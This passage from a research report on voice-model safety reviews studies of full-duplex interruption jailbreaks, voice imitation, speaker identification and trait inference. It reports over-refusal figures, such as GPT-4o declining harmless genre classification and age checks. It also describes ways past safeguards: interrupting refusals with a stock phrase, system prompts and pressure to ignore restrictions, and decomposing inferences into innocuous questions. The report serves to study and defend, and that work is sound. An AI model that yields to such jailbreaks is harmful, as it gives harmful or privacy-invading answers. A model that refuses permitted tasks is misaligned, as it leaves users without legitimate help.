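| PersonaPlex-RL, HarmBench | 14.7% | 30.2% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 28.3% |
| FLM-Audio, HarmBench | 6.5% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| BayLing-Duplex, HarmBench | 31.3% | 20.0% | 13.7% | not tested | 25.7% |

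Roh and colleagues judged each answer as a whole, so they didn't count how many refusals turned into harmful answers, but their figures imply that some did. With PersonaPlex, the program detected and interrupted a refusal in about 84% of AdvBench trials. Even if all of the other 16% ended in harmful answers, about 20% of all requests must still have got a harmful answer that included a stock refusal. Without an interruption, only 6.5% got any harmful answer.

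### How much of the effect was timing?

The follow-up control helps to separate the words from the timing. For PersonaPlex on AdvBench, the total increase splits as follows:

40.3 − 6.5 = (31.2 − 6.5) + (40.3 − 31.2)

33.8 = 24.7 + 9.1

So about 25 of the 34 percentage points came from saying the phrase at all, and about 9 from saying it during the answer. For PersonaPlex-RL, about 11 of the 39 points came from the timing.

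Even the 9 points are uncertain. The team chose the phrase for its effect on PersonaPlex when it interrupted refusals to these same requests, and 40.3% is the better of the results from two delays. Both choices favour the interruption. The follow-up may also have been at a disadvantage, because the team played it only after detecting that the answer had ended. With FLM-Audio, it was played in fewer than half of the trials, and the paper doesn't give the share for PersonaPlex. If some PersonaPlex trials also had no follow-up, the control understates the effect of the words.

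HarmBench is a fairer test because the team didn't use it to choose phrases. On HarmBench, interrupting PersonaPlex scored only two points higher than the follow-up, less than the variation between runs. With PersonaPlex-RL, both controls did better than the short delay. Timing therefore gave no consistent advantage. The same phrase might also work as an ordinary follow-up against a turn-based assistant, which a user can't interrupt in this way.

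The phrase in the table barely changed FLM-Audio's rate. At the shorter delay, a different phrase raised it from 19.3% to 29.6% on AdvBench and from 6.5% to 20.2% on HarmBench. Judging by recordings without interruptions, FLM-Audio would have been speaking at that moment in only 5% of trials, so the phrase nearly always arrived before the answer and worked more like an extra sentence in the request. The increase disappeared at the longer delay, when the model would usually have been speaking.

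### Why BayLing-Duplex's rate fell

BayLing-Duplex gave harmful answers to 41.2% of AdvBench requests when nobody interrupted, the highest rate of the four models. It had no system prompt telling it to refuse. Interruptions lowered the rate, and one interrupting phrase brought it down to 11.4%.

The most likely explanation is that the interruption cut off answers that would have been harmful. Roh and colleagues judged only what the model said aloud, and they warn that an interruption may silence or shorten its speech. Separate tests in *D2* (2026) fit this explanation. BayLing-Duplex yielded to every interruption, then took 5.2 seconds on average to respond, compared with about 0.4 seconds for the fastest version of the *D2* model. Its replies after interruptions also scored lower for quality, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 4.6. If some of Roh and colleagues' recordings ended during such a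 long gap, they would have missed whatever came next. Roh and colleagues don't explain how they decided that an answer was complete.

The follow-up control also supports this explanation. When the phrase came after the answer, the AdvBench rate was 40.3%, almost the same as with no phrase. A user who wants harmful instructions from BayLing-Duplex can let it finish answering, so the lower rate does not show that the model is safer.

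### Interruptions that don't push for an answer

Other tests suggest that interruption alone doesn't weaken a model's refusals. In *MTR-DuplexBench*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) played AdvBench requests in ten-round conversations. In one version, each request came after the model had finished speaking, and in the other, it interrupted the previous answer. Moshi avoided harmful answers 91.0% of the time without interruptions and 90.7% with them. For Freeze-Omni, another open full-duplex model, the rates were 99.7% and 99.5%.

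These interruptions were new requests, unrelated to the answer they cut off, so the model could refuse again. DuplexJail instead used phrases meant to get an answer to the original request. Moshi may also have given some safe answers by accident, since it answered only 42% of harmless questions correctly over ten rounds.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) used a more responsive partner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. It played a user who pursued a risky goal in stages, on subjects such as illegal activity, privacy and harassment. A judge model scored, from 1 to 5, how well the tested system recognised the danger and kept to its limits.

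| Tested system | Patient user | User who may interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 4.53 | 4.44 |
| Freeze-Omni | 4.27 | 3.94 |
| Moshi | 3.51 | 3.67 |

Two of the three scores were lower with the interrupting user, and the third was higher. That user interrupted mainly to move the conversation along, so this didn't test interruption as a jailbreak.

An attacker that adapts could be harder to resist than a recording. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) had open full-duplex models, including PersonaPlex, talk to each other for a minute. In one task, one model guarded a secret while the other tried to extract it. The same defender leaked its secret in 39% to 63% of conversations, depending on which model was attacking. Tests with DuplexJail's fixed phrases may therefore underestimate what a persistent person could do.

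### Does training for smoother conversation weaken refusals?

In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) trained a version of PersonaPlex, called PersonaPlex-RL, to take turns better. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and the training strengthens those that score highly. The model earned points for staying silent while the user paused, replying promptly, murmuring at suitable moments and responding quickly to interruptions. A language model also scored some replies for relevance and naturalness, but no part of the scoring rewarded refusals.

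The team took its training clips from one of two collections of human conversations, and measured safety with *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2*:

| Model | Before | After training on Fisher phone calls | After training on Seamless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaPlex | 3.26 | 3.00 | 3.28 |
| Moshi | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.44 |

Only PersonaPlex trained on Fisher got worse. Ohashi and colleagues suggest that the friendly, cooperative style of those calls overrode some of its caution. In their example, the retrained model responded to a harmful request with short agreeable remarks such as "Yeah", but the original model hadn't refused it either. The drop of 0.26 is also small for this benchmark. Moshi scored 3.67 when Lin and colleagues tested it with an interrupting user, and 2.72 in Ohashi and colleagues' similar test.

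DuplexJail adds stronger evidence about the training that had looked harmless. The public PersonaPlex-RL was trained on Seamless, according to Kyutai's *moshika-rl-seamless*, the page for the released models. In all 24 comparisons in DuplexJail's tables, PersonaPlex-RL gave harmful answers more often than the original PersonaPlex, even though both models had the same system prompt.

Better handling of interruptions can't be the whole explanation, because PersonaPlex-RL's rate was also higher when nobody interrupted (9.4% compared with 6.5% on AdvBench). Training that rewards quick, relevant replies may make a model more likely to go along with the user. The retrained model may also give fuller answers, including harmful ones. The 24 comparisons all involve the same two models, so they can't show that turn-taking training generally weakens refusals, but they are reason enough for a developer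 to repeat its safety tests after such training, even when one benchmark shows no change.

### Commercial systems

DuplexJail tested only open research models, and similar published tests of commercial full-duplex systems are hard to find. GPT-Realtime's score of 4.44 is the nearest equivalent, but that model used a separate detector to find the end of each turn. OpenAI's list of areas tested before GPT-Live's release includes impersonation, scams and altered audio. Interruptions aren't on the list, although the testers may have used them.

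Most other benchmarks measure how smoothly a model handles an interruption, and Negi and colleagues found that few check the state of the conversation afterwards. *IndicFDB* (2026) reports that GPT-Live answered interruptions within about a third of a second, while three other commercial systems took between one and two seconds. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems, including commercial ones from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its safety-related test is about when a model should interrupt the user, for example in a dangerous situation while driving.

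A commercial system has safeguards that the models in DuplexJail lacked, including checks that can cut off a reply mid-sentence, but interruptions can make those checks harder. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) explains that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure still need separate turns. A server therefore divides GPT-Live's overlapping speech into messages, and the text, timing and speaker of the newest message can change as more speech arrives. An interrupting phrase like DuplexJail's contains nothing harmful by itself, so a check would also need the earlier request and the model's reply.

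Outside researchers can now study interruptions directly. OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September 2026, according to its *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

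## Can a voice model be led to imitate people or sing songs?

A voice model can break a rule with the sound of its answer as well as its words, by copying a real person's voice or singing a copyrighted song. End-to-end models can learn to do both, so developers have to train the behaviour away or block it. OpenAI described in some detail how it did this for GPT-4o in 2024. It has published much less about GPT-Live, and it is hard to find systematic tests of whether a user can get a live voice model to imitate someone.

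Other voice software has already shown the potential harm. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (2026) describes criminals using cloned voices to pose as trusted people and authorise large payments, and AI models using artists' voices without permission.

### Why a model can copy its user

An end-to-end speech model predicts the next sound from everything in its context, which during a call includes the user's voice. In recordings of conversations, one voice continues for a while before another takes over, so a model that learns to predict them has to learn to continue whichever voice is speaking. A transcription pipeline normally can't copy its user's voice, because that voice never reaches the synthesiser.

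GPT-4o seems to have used its ability to imitate voices to produce its normal voice. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card describes training the model to answer in the voice of a sample in the system message, which comes before the conversation. Once the user speaks, the context contains at least two voices the model could continue, so the training has to make it use the sample's voice and never the user's.

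*Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information about the user's voice is present in the internal states of two full-duplex models. A program was trained to decide from those states whether two recordings came from the same speaker. It was wrong 6.4% of the time with Moshi, compared with 50% for guessing. With SALM-Duplex, whose encoder came from a speech recogniser, it was wrong 28.5% of the time. Replacing that encoder with one designed to reproduce sound faithfully lowered the error to 11.2%. Training for speech recognition teaches an encoder to keep the words and discard much of the voice, so the model has less of the voice to imitate.

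The team didn't test whether either model would speak in the user's voice, and a model doesn't necessarily use everything its internal states contain. But one of their privacy measures, a program that disguises the user's voice before the sound reaches the model, should also make copying harder. It raised the error for Moshi to 36.9%, but it also made conversation worse, with one measure of answer quality falling from 0.50 to 0.39.

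A model can copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. *MimicLM* (2026) describes a model built for voice imitation that needs only a three-second sample. OpenAI's developer documentation says that some customers can give GPT-Live a voice taken from a recording, which must contain at least five seconds of speech. Many people would speak for that long in their first request to a voice assistant.

### The "No!" recording

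During testing, GPT-4o occasionally copied people's voices without being asked. OpenAI published one example, in which a tester speaks and the model starts answering in a male voice. The model then cries "No!" and continues the sentence in a voice that sounds like the tester's. Laptop Mag's *I was excited for this new ChatGPT feature* describes the change as a sudden shift in the middle of the answer.

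OpenAI called such cases rare but gave no count. It linked some of them to short, often inaudible messages from the user, caused by a cough or background noise, such as in a car. It added that voice conversations have more turns than typed ones, and that more of those turns are cut off or malformed. heise online's *ChatGPT imitated the user's voice during internal OpenAI tests* reports a suggestion from Ars Technica that noise could act like an accidental instruction and override the preset voice. A simpler possibility is that the model continued the user's turn instead of starting its own, because more speech from the user is likely when the turn contains almost nothing. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either explanation.

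This wasn't a jailbreak, since nobody was trying to make the model copy a voice. But OpenAI acknowledged that unintentional copying was still a weakness of the model, and the company relied on a second program to catch it.

### The safeguards of 2024

OpenAI started by training GPT-4o on example answers in preset voices, which it had created with voice actors. It also trained the model to refuse requests for copyrighted content, in audio as well as text.

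A separate classifier compared the model's voice with the preset voice for that conversation while the model was speaking. If the voices didn't match, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation. A user might still hear a moment of the wrong voice, because the classifier needs some sound to compare.

For music, OpenAI adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations and built new filters to detect and block music in the model's output. It also instructed the model not to sing.

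Of these safeguards against copying and singing, OpenAI published results only for the voice classifier, in the form of precision and recall:

precision = correct alarms ÷ all alarms

recall = deviations caught ÷ all deviations

The classifier caught every deviation in the test, both in English and in other languages (recall 1.0). It raised about one false alarm for every 24 correct ones in English (precision 0.96) and one for every 19 in other languages (precision 0.95).

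The number of false alarms in real use could be very different, because precision depends on how common deviations are. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the English test conversations contained one, but as an illustration, suppose half did. A precision of 0.96 would then mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of normal conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 10,000 contained a copied voice, there would be about 400 false alarms for each correct one. OpenAI acknowledged that the system might disconnect more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. heise online misread this as a warning that imitation was more likely in other languages.

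The figure for other languages is an average across roughly the 20 most widely spoken, and OpenAI noted that the classifier wouldn't work equally well in all of them. The perfect recall is also less certain than it looks, because OpenAI didn't say how many deviations it tested. If it tested 100 and the classifier caught them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%.

### What counts as a deviation?

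OpenAI says the system caught 100% of "meaningful deviations" from the preset voice, but it didn't define "meaningful". The test included other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and a range of human voices. This is good evidence that the classifier detects a switch to a clearly different speaker. The test doesn't show how far a voice can drift before the classifier flags it, or whether the classifier would catch a copy that lasts one word or a copy of someone who already sounds much like the preset voice.

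A deviation could reasonably be defined as meaningful if listeners hear a different person. *VIPBench* (2026) collected listeners' judgments of cloned voices, which a developer could use to set a threshold. But its 100 speakers are all public figures who speak American English, and the clones in its main set all come from one commercial system, so the threshold might be wrong for a private person speaking Portuguese, for example.

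People also use "imitation" to mean things other than a copied voice. The table compares a copied voice with an impression, an accent and a song.

| What the user hears | 2024 safeguards that apply | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of a specific person's voice | Training on preset voices, output-voice classifier | Slight drift, very short copies |
| A recognisable impression in the preset voice | General ban on deceiving people | Most impressions, if the speaker still matches |
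| An accent | None, because OpenAI allows accents | Nothing that breaks a rule |
| A protected tune | Refusal training, music filters, instruction not to sing | Hesitant or unaccompanied singing |
| Protected lyrics, spoken or rapped | Refusal training, text filters | Short or altered passages |

Impressions are the hardest case for a classifier that compares speakers. A comedian can evoke a politician through phrasing and rhythm while still sounding like themselves, and a voice model might do the same. If ChatGPT kept its preset voice in the explicit rap described earlier, there was no change of speaker for the classifier to detect. A stricter classifier might catch more impressions, but it would also be more likely to misclassify a permitted accent as a new speaker and end the call.

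Songs need several safeguards because the words, the tune and the recording can each be protected by copyright. A text filter can find lyrics in a transcript but would miss a hummed tune. A music filter might catch the tune, though it might miss spoken lyrics. If the model closely reproduced a singer's recording, the output-voice classifier might also flag it because the voice would no longer match the preset. None of these safeguards stopped the "Eleanor Rigby" duet. The music filter may not have classified a wavering voice as music, or OpenAI may have changed the filter by then. OpenAI had listed copyrighted content among the risks for which its safeguards were "nascent or still in development".

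A ban on all singing also blocks songs that nobody owns, so it causes some over-refusal by design. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some audio tasks that other models did well on, often because it refused them. For example, it declined to classify the genre of a piece of music, a harmless task that doesn't involve reproducing the music. The refusals resemble OpenAI's restrictions on copyrighted audio, but the test couldn't show which safeguard caused them.

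### GPT-Live's rules

In its launch announcement, OpenAI says GPT-Live is for conversation and not for impersonation, and it promises safeguards against imitating a real person's voice but doesn't describe them.

The GPT-Live system card reports that testers working without the surrounding filters found the model already followed OpenAI's policies on impersonation and voice cloning, and calls both "policy-compliant by default". If so, GPT-Live depends less on an output classifier than GPT-4o did. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts or explain how the testers tried to make the model copy a voice. "By default" might describe the model before any safety training, since the testers started that early, or a later version. The card doesn't mention singing, music filters or an output-voice classifier, so it's unclear which of the 2024 safeguards are still in use.

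ChatGPT now offers the nine original preset voices and 15 newer ones, most of them for languages other than English, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*. Choosing a different voice during a conversation starts a new call. A change of speaker within a call should therefore always be an error, which makes these errors easier for a classifier to detect. Users can still ask for a different tone or pace. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will retire Advanced Voice Mode, the product for which it built the 2024 safeguards.

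Developers who build on GPT-Live have more freedom, because any of them can create a new voice by describing its accent, age, pitch and texture in writing. Each organisation can create up to 100 of these voices. OpenAI tells developers not to request a named person, a public figure or a fictional character, and it doesn't allow children's voices. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, also forbid customers to reproduce anyone's voice this way without express consent. These rules apply to customers and don't show what the software would refuse. Someone could describe a celebrity's voice in detail without giving a name, then try again until the result was close.

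Copying a voice from a recording requires OpenAI's approval and two recordings. One is a sample of the voice to be copied, and in the other the speaker reads a fixed sentence giving consent. OpenAI rejects the sample if the speakers don't match, so a fraudster can't combine a politician's speech with a consent recording in his own voice. He might pass the check by using another cloning tool to fake the politician's consent, because OpenAI's documentation describes checking that the voices match but not that a live person read the sentence.

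### Consent and watermarks elsewhere

Companies that sell voice cloning can't ban imitation, so they rely mainly on consent. *HeyGen Voice* (2026) describes a service that requires verified consent from the person whose voice a customer clones, and lets that person have the voice removed later. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish speech synthesiser with two levels of checking. For its more elaborate clones, the speaker has to read something live, and software compares the voices. For instant clones, the user only has to declare that the speaker agreed. The developers acknowledge that nothing else prevents misuse of instant clones, and that they don't yet watermark the audio.

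OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 blocks prompts that aim to imitate living artists or existing works, and OpenAI accepts removal requests from creators, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. A rule against imitating artists can be broader than a rule about voices, since in principle it covers an impression of a singer even if the voice isn't a close copy.

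A watermark can help identify AI-generated audio after it has been made. In July 2026, OpenAI added SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to GPT-Live audio. SynthID puts a signal into the content itself, whereas ordinary metadata can disappear when someone uploads or converts a file. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains how OpenAI combines the watermark with metadata for images and has since extended the watermark to audio.

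If OpenAI's checking tool finds the watermark in a recording attributed to a politician, that is strong evidence that the politician didn't say it. A recording may still be fake if the tool finds nothing, because someone may have removed the watermark or used another company's model. OpenAI gives a similar warning about images. The watermark also can't show whose voice the model was imitating, and it won't help someone who gets a fraudulent phone call unless they record it and check the file. OpenAI's announcement has no figures on how well the watermark survives a telephone line.

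OpenAI's terms forbid distributing ChatGPT's spoken output as a standalone recording, whether or not the model broke a rule to produce it.

### The nearest published tests

The closest tests to this question measure whether a model keeps its own voice, not whether a user can make it adopt another. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran 90 simulated English conversations with each of four open models, each planned to last ten minutes. They used software to compare the model's voice in each later minute with its voice in the first. The voices of Moshi and PersonaPlex drifted gradually, Raon-SpeechChat's drifted mostly in the last two or three minutes, and MiniCPM-o 4.5's stayed fairly stable.

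The team didn't compare the models' voices with the simulated user's, so this doesn't show that the models were taking on their users' voices. The drift may also have been part of a general breakdown. By the last minute, PersonaPlex and Raon-SpeechChat scored barely above 1 out of 5 for conversation quality, and a speech recogniser could make out almost none of their intended words.

*NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) reports a smaller drift in a model's speech component. When the model used a voice that wasn't in its training data, its similarity to the voice sample fell from 0.757 to 0.685 over a longer conversation. The developers attribute this mainly to the unfamiliar voice. Preset voices used in training may therefore be more stable than custom ones. Testers could also try long calls, in addition to asking directly for an imitation.

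A test of deliberate imitation would need a target speaker who had agreed to take part, a stated number of attempts, and a score based on the sound instead of a transcript. Speaker-comparison software could calculate

similarity(output, target) − similarity(output, preset voice)

A result above zero would mean the output was closer to the target than to the preset voice. Listeners would have to judge impressions, because these can be recognisable even when the score is far below zero. For songs, testers could count protected lyrics and tunes separately, and include out-of-copyright songs to measure over-refusal. Outsiders could run these tests on the finished product, but only OpenAI could repeat them with the filters off to see how much GPT-Live relies on them.

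## Can a voice model be led to identify speakers or guess traits?

A woman might play a voicemail to an assistant and ask who left it, how old he sounds and whether he might be ill. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) explains that a voice carries information about identity, physical state, health, emotion and demographic traits. The assistant's reply would contain only a name, a number or a mild remark, with no dangerous instructions for a text filter to catch. The harm comes from the inference, because a correct answer tells her something the man didn't choose to reveal, and a wrong one may lead her to misjudge him.

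The person at risk is often someone other than the user. *The Man Behind the Sound* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who collect recordings from hidden microphones, scam calls or social media, profile the speakers, and then sell the profiles or use them for fraud.

### Refuse, hedge or answer

OpenAI's GPT-4o system card sets different rules for different questions about a speaker.

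| Type of question | Example | What GPT-4o should do |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker identification from the voice | Which celebrity is saying this random sentence? | Refuse |
| Identification from the words | Who said "four score and seven years ago"? | Answer (Abraham Lincoln) |
| Ungrounded inference, about a trait that audio can't establish | How intelligent is this speaker? | Refuse |
| Sensitive trait attribution, about a trait that audio may suggest | What accent does this speaker have? | Give a hedged answer, such as that the speaker sounds British |

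OpenAI's examples of ungrounded inferences also include race, occupation, religion, politics, personality, sexual preference and criminal history. Nationality is in the other list, with accent. Neither list includes age, health or mood, so the card doesn't settle two of the woman's three questions.

OpenAI compared an early version of GPT-4o with the released version. The released version correctly refused 98% of forbidden identification requests, up from 83%, and answered 83% of permitted ones, up from 70%. Because both rates rose, the training can't simply have made the model refuse more often. But the released version still wrongly refused about one permitted request in six.

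For questions about traits, correct behaviour rose from 60% to 84%. Both refusals to make ungrounded inferences and hedged answers about sensitive traits count as correct. The remaining 16% could therefore be guesses about intelligence, refusals to discuss an accent, or both. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests.

### Putting a name to a voice

Outside researchers soon got GPT-4o to name speakers. In *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, He, Qi and colleagues (2025) collected up to 150 clips of each of 12 public figures from videos published after the model's training data ended. They removed clips whose speaker GPT-4o could name from a transcript alone. They then wrote five system prompts that made the model more willing to answer, and used the most common answer.

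GPT-4o refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of the requests, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it was right about Donald Trump every time, Kamala Harris 72% of the time, Billie Eilish 43% and the poet Ocean Vuong 12%. With so many possible names, even 12% is far better than chance. The topic may have helped a little, because a clue too weak to identify someone by itself can still narrow the choice. The figures don't show how often GPT-4o mistook a stranger's voice for one of these people's.

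The study shows that the model had learned to connect voices with names and that its refusals depended heavily on its instructions. This result is consistent with OpenAI's 98%, since a system prompt that encourages identification is a harder test than a plain request. It also isn't a spoken jailbreak, because someone talking to ChatGPT can't write the system prompt.

A private person's voice is unlikely to have appeared in training with a name attached, but someone with a labelled recording could ask a model whether a second recording has the same speaker. *SEA-SpeechBench* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on such comparisons using speech from South-East Asia. GPT-4o refused 89.5% of the time and was right every time it answered. It may have answered only the easiest cases, but the result suggests that it often refused comparisons it could have made. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Omni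 answered more often but scored only 58 and 56 out of 100, when guessing would score about 50 if the two answers were equally common.

The wording of the request may matter here too. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* used two sets of questions about whether recordings had the same speaker. The sets posed essentially the same task, but GPT-4o tended to refuse one and answer the other, which the researchers attribute to differences in the instructions. GPT-4o also refused to count the speakers in a recording, even though counting them would not identify anyone.

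### Can it tell, and will it say?

A model that never states a person's income may be refusing to, or may be unable to guess it. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and refusals separately for 13 models and eight traits. They used more than 22,000 clips, mostly from public lectures, and took the correct answers from biographies and other records. In the table, the first figure is the share of all clips for which the model stated the right answer, and the second is the share for which it refused.

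| Model | Gender | Age | Income | Accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Audio | 4% / 63% | 3% / 26% | under 1% / 94% | 6% / 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% / 1% | 39% / 0% | 35% / 46% | 54% / 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% / 2% | 16% / 8% | 7% / 61% | 40% / 16% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 96% / under 1% | 21% / 1% | 61% / under 1% | 28% / under 1% |
| Kimi-Audio | 95% / under 1% | 37% / under 1% | 2% / 6% | 36% / under 1% |

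Most models could recognise gender and readily stated it. GPT-4o refused far more often, and its refusal rate probably understates its caution. It gave the right gender for 4% of the clips, and neither refused nor answered correctly for about 32%. Random guesses on the clips it didn't refuse would have been right for about 18% of all clips, so many of the responses in that 32% were presumably evasive answers that the judge model didn't count as refusals.

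The benchmark treats every correct answer as a privacy leak, whereas OpenAI wants the model to give a hedged answer about accents. The 54% of cases in which GPT-4o refused to name an accent therefore count as good behaviour under the benchmark but as over-refusals under OpenAI's rule.

A model can guess a trait accurately without hearing it in the speaker's voice. HearSay also tested the questions with empty audio to see what each model would guess without a voice. MERaLiON and Kimi-Audio gave much the same spread of answers either way, particularly for social traits such as income. MERaLiON's 52% accuracy on income is therefore weak evidence that income is audible. Qwen3-Omni-Flash did change its answers when it heard a voice. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 11 percentage points on income and 22 on accent, but the same request made some other models less accurate.

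The team concludes that the information came from the voice itself, because models given only transcripts did much worse. But the transcript-only models scored well below random guessing, which suggests that they often gave no usable answer. So the comparison doesn't rule out that the speakers' words helped.

A written instruction to protect privacy made six models refuse to guess some traits much more often. Their average refusal rate rose from 28% to almost 100% for income and from 5% to 58% for education, but stayed below 1% for gender.

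In *AudioTrust*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) found less improvement. They mixed 300 voice recordings with background sounds and asked 14 models about traits such as age and ethnicity. The models refused 9% of the time on average, and 12% when instructed to protect privacy. With that instruction, the refusal rate of GPT-4o's audio model rose from 7% to 20%. The same model refused 92% of requests to reveal private details that someone had spoken aloud, such as an account number, so it evidently treated spoken details as private much more often than inferred traits. But the test counted only refusals on privacy grounds, so it didn't count a reply that the model couldn't tell someone's age.

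These differences in counting help explain why refusal rates for GPT-4o vary so much between tests. The model refused nearly all questions about age in *A Preliminary Exploration* and 26% of them in HearSay, but few questions about traits of any kind in AudioTrust. The tests also used different wording, recordings and possibly model versions, so no single rate describes how readily GPT-4o guesses a trait.

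### Getting the inference indirectly

A user can also add a role or a reason to the question. He et al. gave GPT-4o a system prompt that told it to identify emotions but to refuse to do so in workplaces and schools. The user's message then presented the task as urgent work for a lawyer and pressed the model to ignore restrictions. GPT-4o refused for only 43% of 174 recordings, but it refused every time when given transcripts instead.

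When the model broke the rule and answered, it was often wrong. Given only happiness and anger to choose from, it correctly identified 85% of the happy clips it answered but 48% of the angry ones. An employer who relied on those answers would often have mistaken an angry worker for a happy one.

*The Man Behind the Sound* describes a method in which a text model sends an audio model short follow-up questions about a recording, including its background sounds, and combines the answers into a profile of 12 traits such as health, occupation and marital status. This was at least 9.8 percentage points more accurate than using audio models alone. The researchers designed the method to improve accuracy, but it could also get past refusals, because a model that won't guess whether someone is poor might still describe a crowded room, a cough and a regional accent. Some of the recordings came from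 television dramas, where the "correct" occupation was the character's rather than the actor's.

A model can also act on a trait without stating it, so a rule against naming traits can't prevent this kind of harm. He and colleagues played GPT-4o the same sentence in 43 synthetic voices and asked whether the speaker, a construction worker, should get a promotion. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (35%). The sample was small, and some variations of the test showed little or no bias. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found less helpful answers to women's voices with Eastern European accents on three models, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

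### When an assistant ought to notice

Some inferences about speakers protect them, as in the earlier example of the child and the light bulb. According to *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026), large developers now build age prediction into their products to decide which safeguards to apply.

Stewart and colleagues asked models whether children aged 5 to 11 were over 13. The models wrongly answered yes in 2.5% to 42.5% of usable responses, depending on the model and recordings. In a test with background noise, Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong only 6.1% of the time, but over 27 attempts per child it misclassified 68% of the children as over 13 at least once. A child who can retry an age check may eventually pass it.

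Refusals create another problem, because the product must still treat the user as either a child or an adult. If e is the error rate among usable answers and r is the share of questions without one, the overall error rate for these children is

e × (1 − r), if the product treats unanswered cases as children

e × (1 − r) + r, if it treats them as adults

On six-second clips, GPT-4o's audio model refused about 65% of the time, and 42.5% of the answers it did give were wrong. Its overall error rate is therefore 15% if refusals don't count as errors and 80% if they do. Its replacement, gpt-audio, refused all 924 times it was asked whether the speaker was over 13. Its rates would be 0% and 100%, but neither measures its ability to recognise a child. Because gpt-audio never described anything in a recording, Stewart and colleagues couldn't rule out that the audio had failed to reach it.

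Researchers disagree about when a model should use what it hears. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) accept adaptation to age or gender only when the user asks for it, because unrequested changes may rest on stereotypes. Under VoxSafeBench, a model should notice a child and respond differently without being asked. Adapting unasked makes more sense when a child could get hurt, since an adult mistaken for a child loses little by hearing a safety warning. For career advice or shopping, it makes more sense to wait for the user to ask.

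Ambilduke and colleagues tested eight models and found that they could often recognise a speaker's age or gender, but most failed to adapt their answers to these traits, even when asked. Adding a written label for the speaker improved the answers but also strengthened stereotypes. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), the share of unsafe answers differed by at most 3.8 percentage points between synthetic child and adult voices, which was less than the measurement uncertainty.

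Telling voices apart also has legitimate uses. On a shared device, an assistant has to distinguish between speakers to avoid giving one user's secrets to another, a problem *VoxPrivacy* (2026) tests. It can do this by matching a voice to a consenting user's profile, without naming strangers. An assistant can also slow down and speak gently to a distressed caller without stating a diagnosis.

The setting can change what is acceptable. He and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act bans AI systems from inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with narrow exceptions such as medical use. They recommend giving a language model access to the voice only when the task requires it, and otherwise using a transcription pipeline. Transcription would prevent identification by voice but also remove vocal signs of age. When Stewart and colleagues gave models 30-second recordings of children aged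 8 to 11, Gemini put them over 13 in 12% of its answers and GPT-4o in 2.5%. With transcripts of the same speech, both models did so more than half the time.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Live's testers tried speaker identification, questions about sensitive traits and voices that sounded like children's. It gives no success or refusal rates for these tests, so its 2024 figures for GPT-4o remain the only ones it has published on these limits.

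## Do synthetic voices stand in for human ones in tests?

Most of the success rates in the previous sections come from synthetic speech. If assistants respond differently to human voices, those rates could be too high or too low. The few tests that compared both kinds of voice on the same words got similar results. But those tests were small, and the human speakers read prepared text, which isn't how people normally talk to an assistant.

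### Why testers use synthetic speech

Testers use synthetic voices mainly to save money. *Synthetic Twins* (Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues, 2026) explains that recorded test speech is expensive to collect, depends on the speakers' consent and is scarce in most languages. A synthesiser can read any text, so OpenAI could reuse its existing datasets and scoring tools when it converted its text tests to speech for GPT-4o.

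Synthetic speech also gives testers more control. Qian and Li could change how a request was delivered without changing its words. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) turned 100 harmless conversations into 24,000 harmful ones by rewriting one turn at a time and synthesising it in a voice like the original speaker's. If a safety rating changes, the new turn must be the cause. Other teams can reuse such recordings without exposing anyone's voice.

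Human speech is also rare in some other kinds of voice test. Negi and colleagues found real human speech in only 5 of 21 benchmarks that measure whether a voice agent carried out a task.

### What a synthetic voice can leave out

For *Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025), 47 people recorded 452 conversations from rough outlines instead of scripts. The team left in the background sound. The speakers hesitated, rambled and corrected themselves, and other people sometimes interrupted them. One speaker ordered four of something and immediately changed it to six. Models did especially badly on such corrections, passing only 18% of those conversations on average. That rate is low partly because the speakers deliberately kept going until a model failed.

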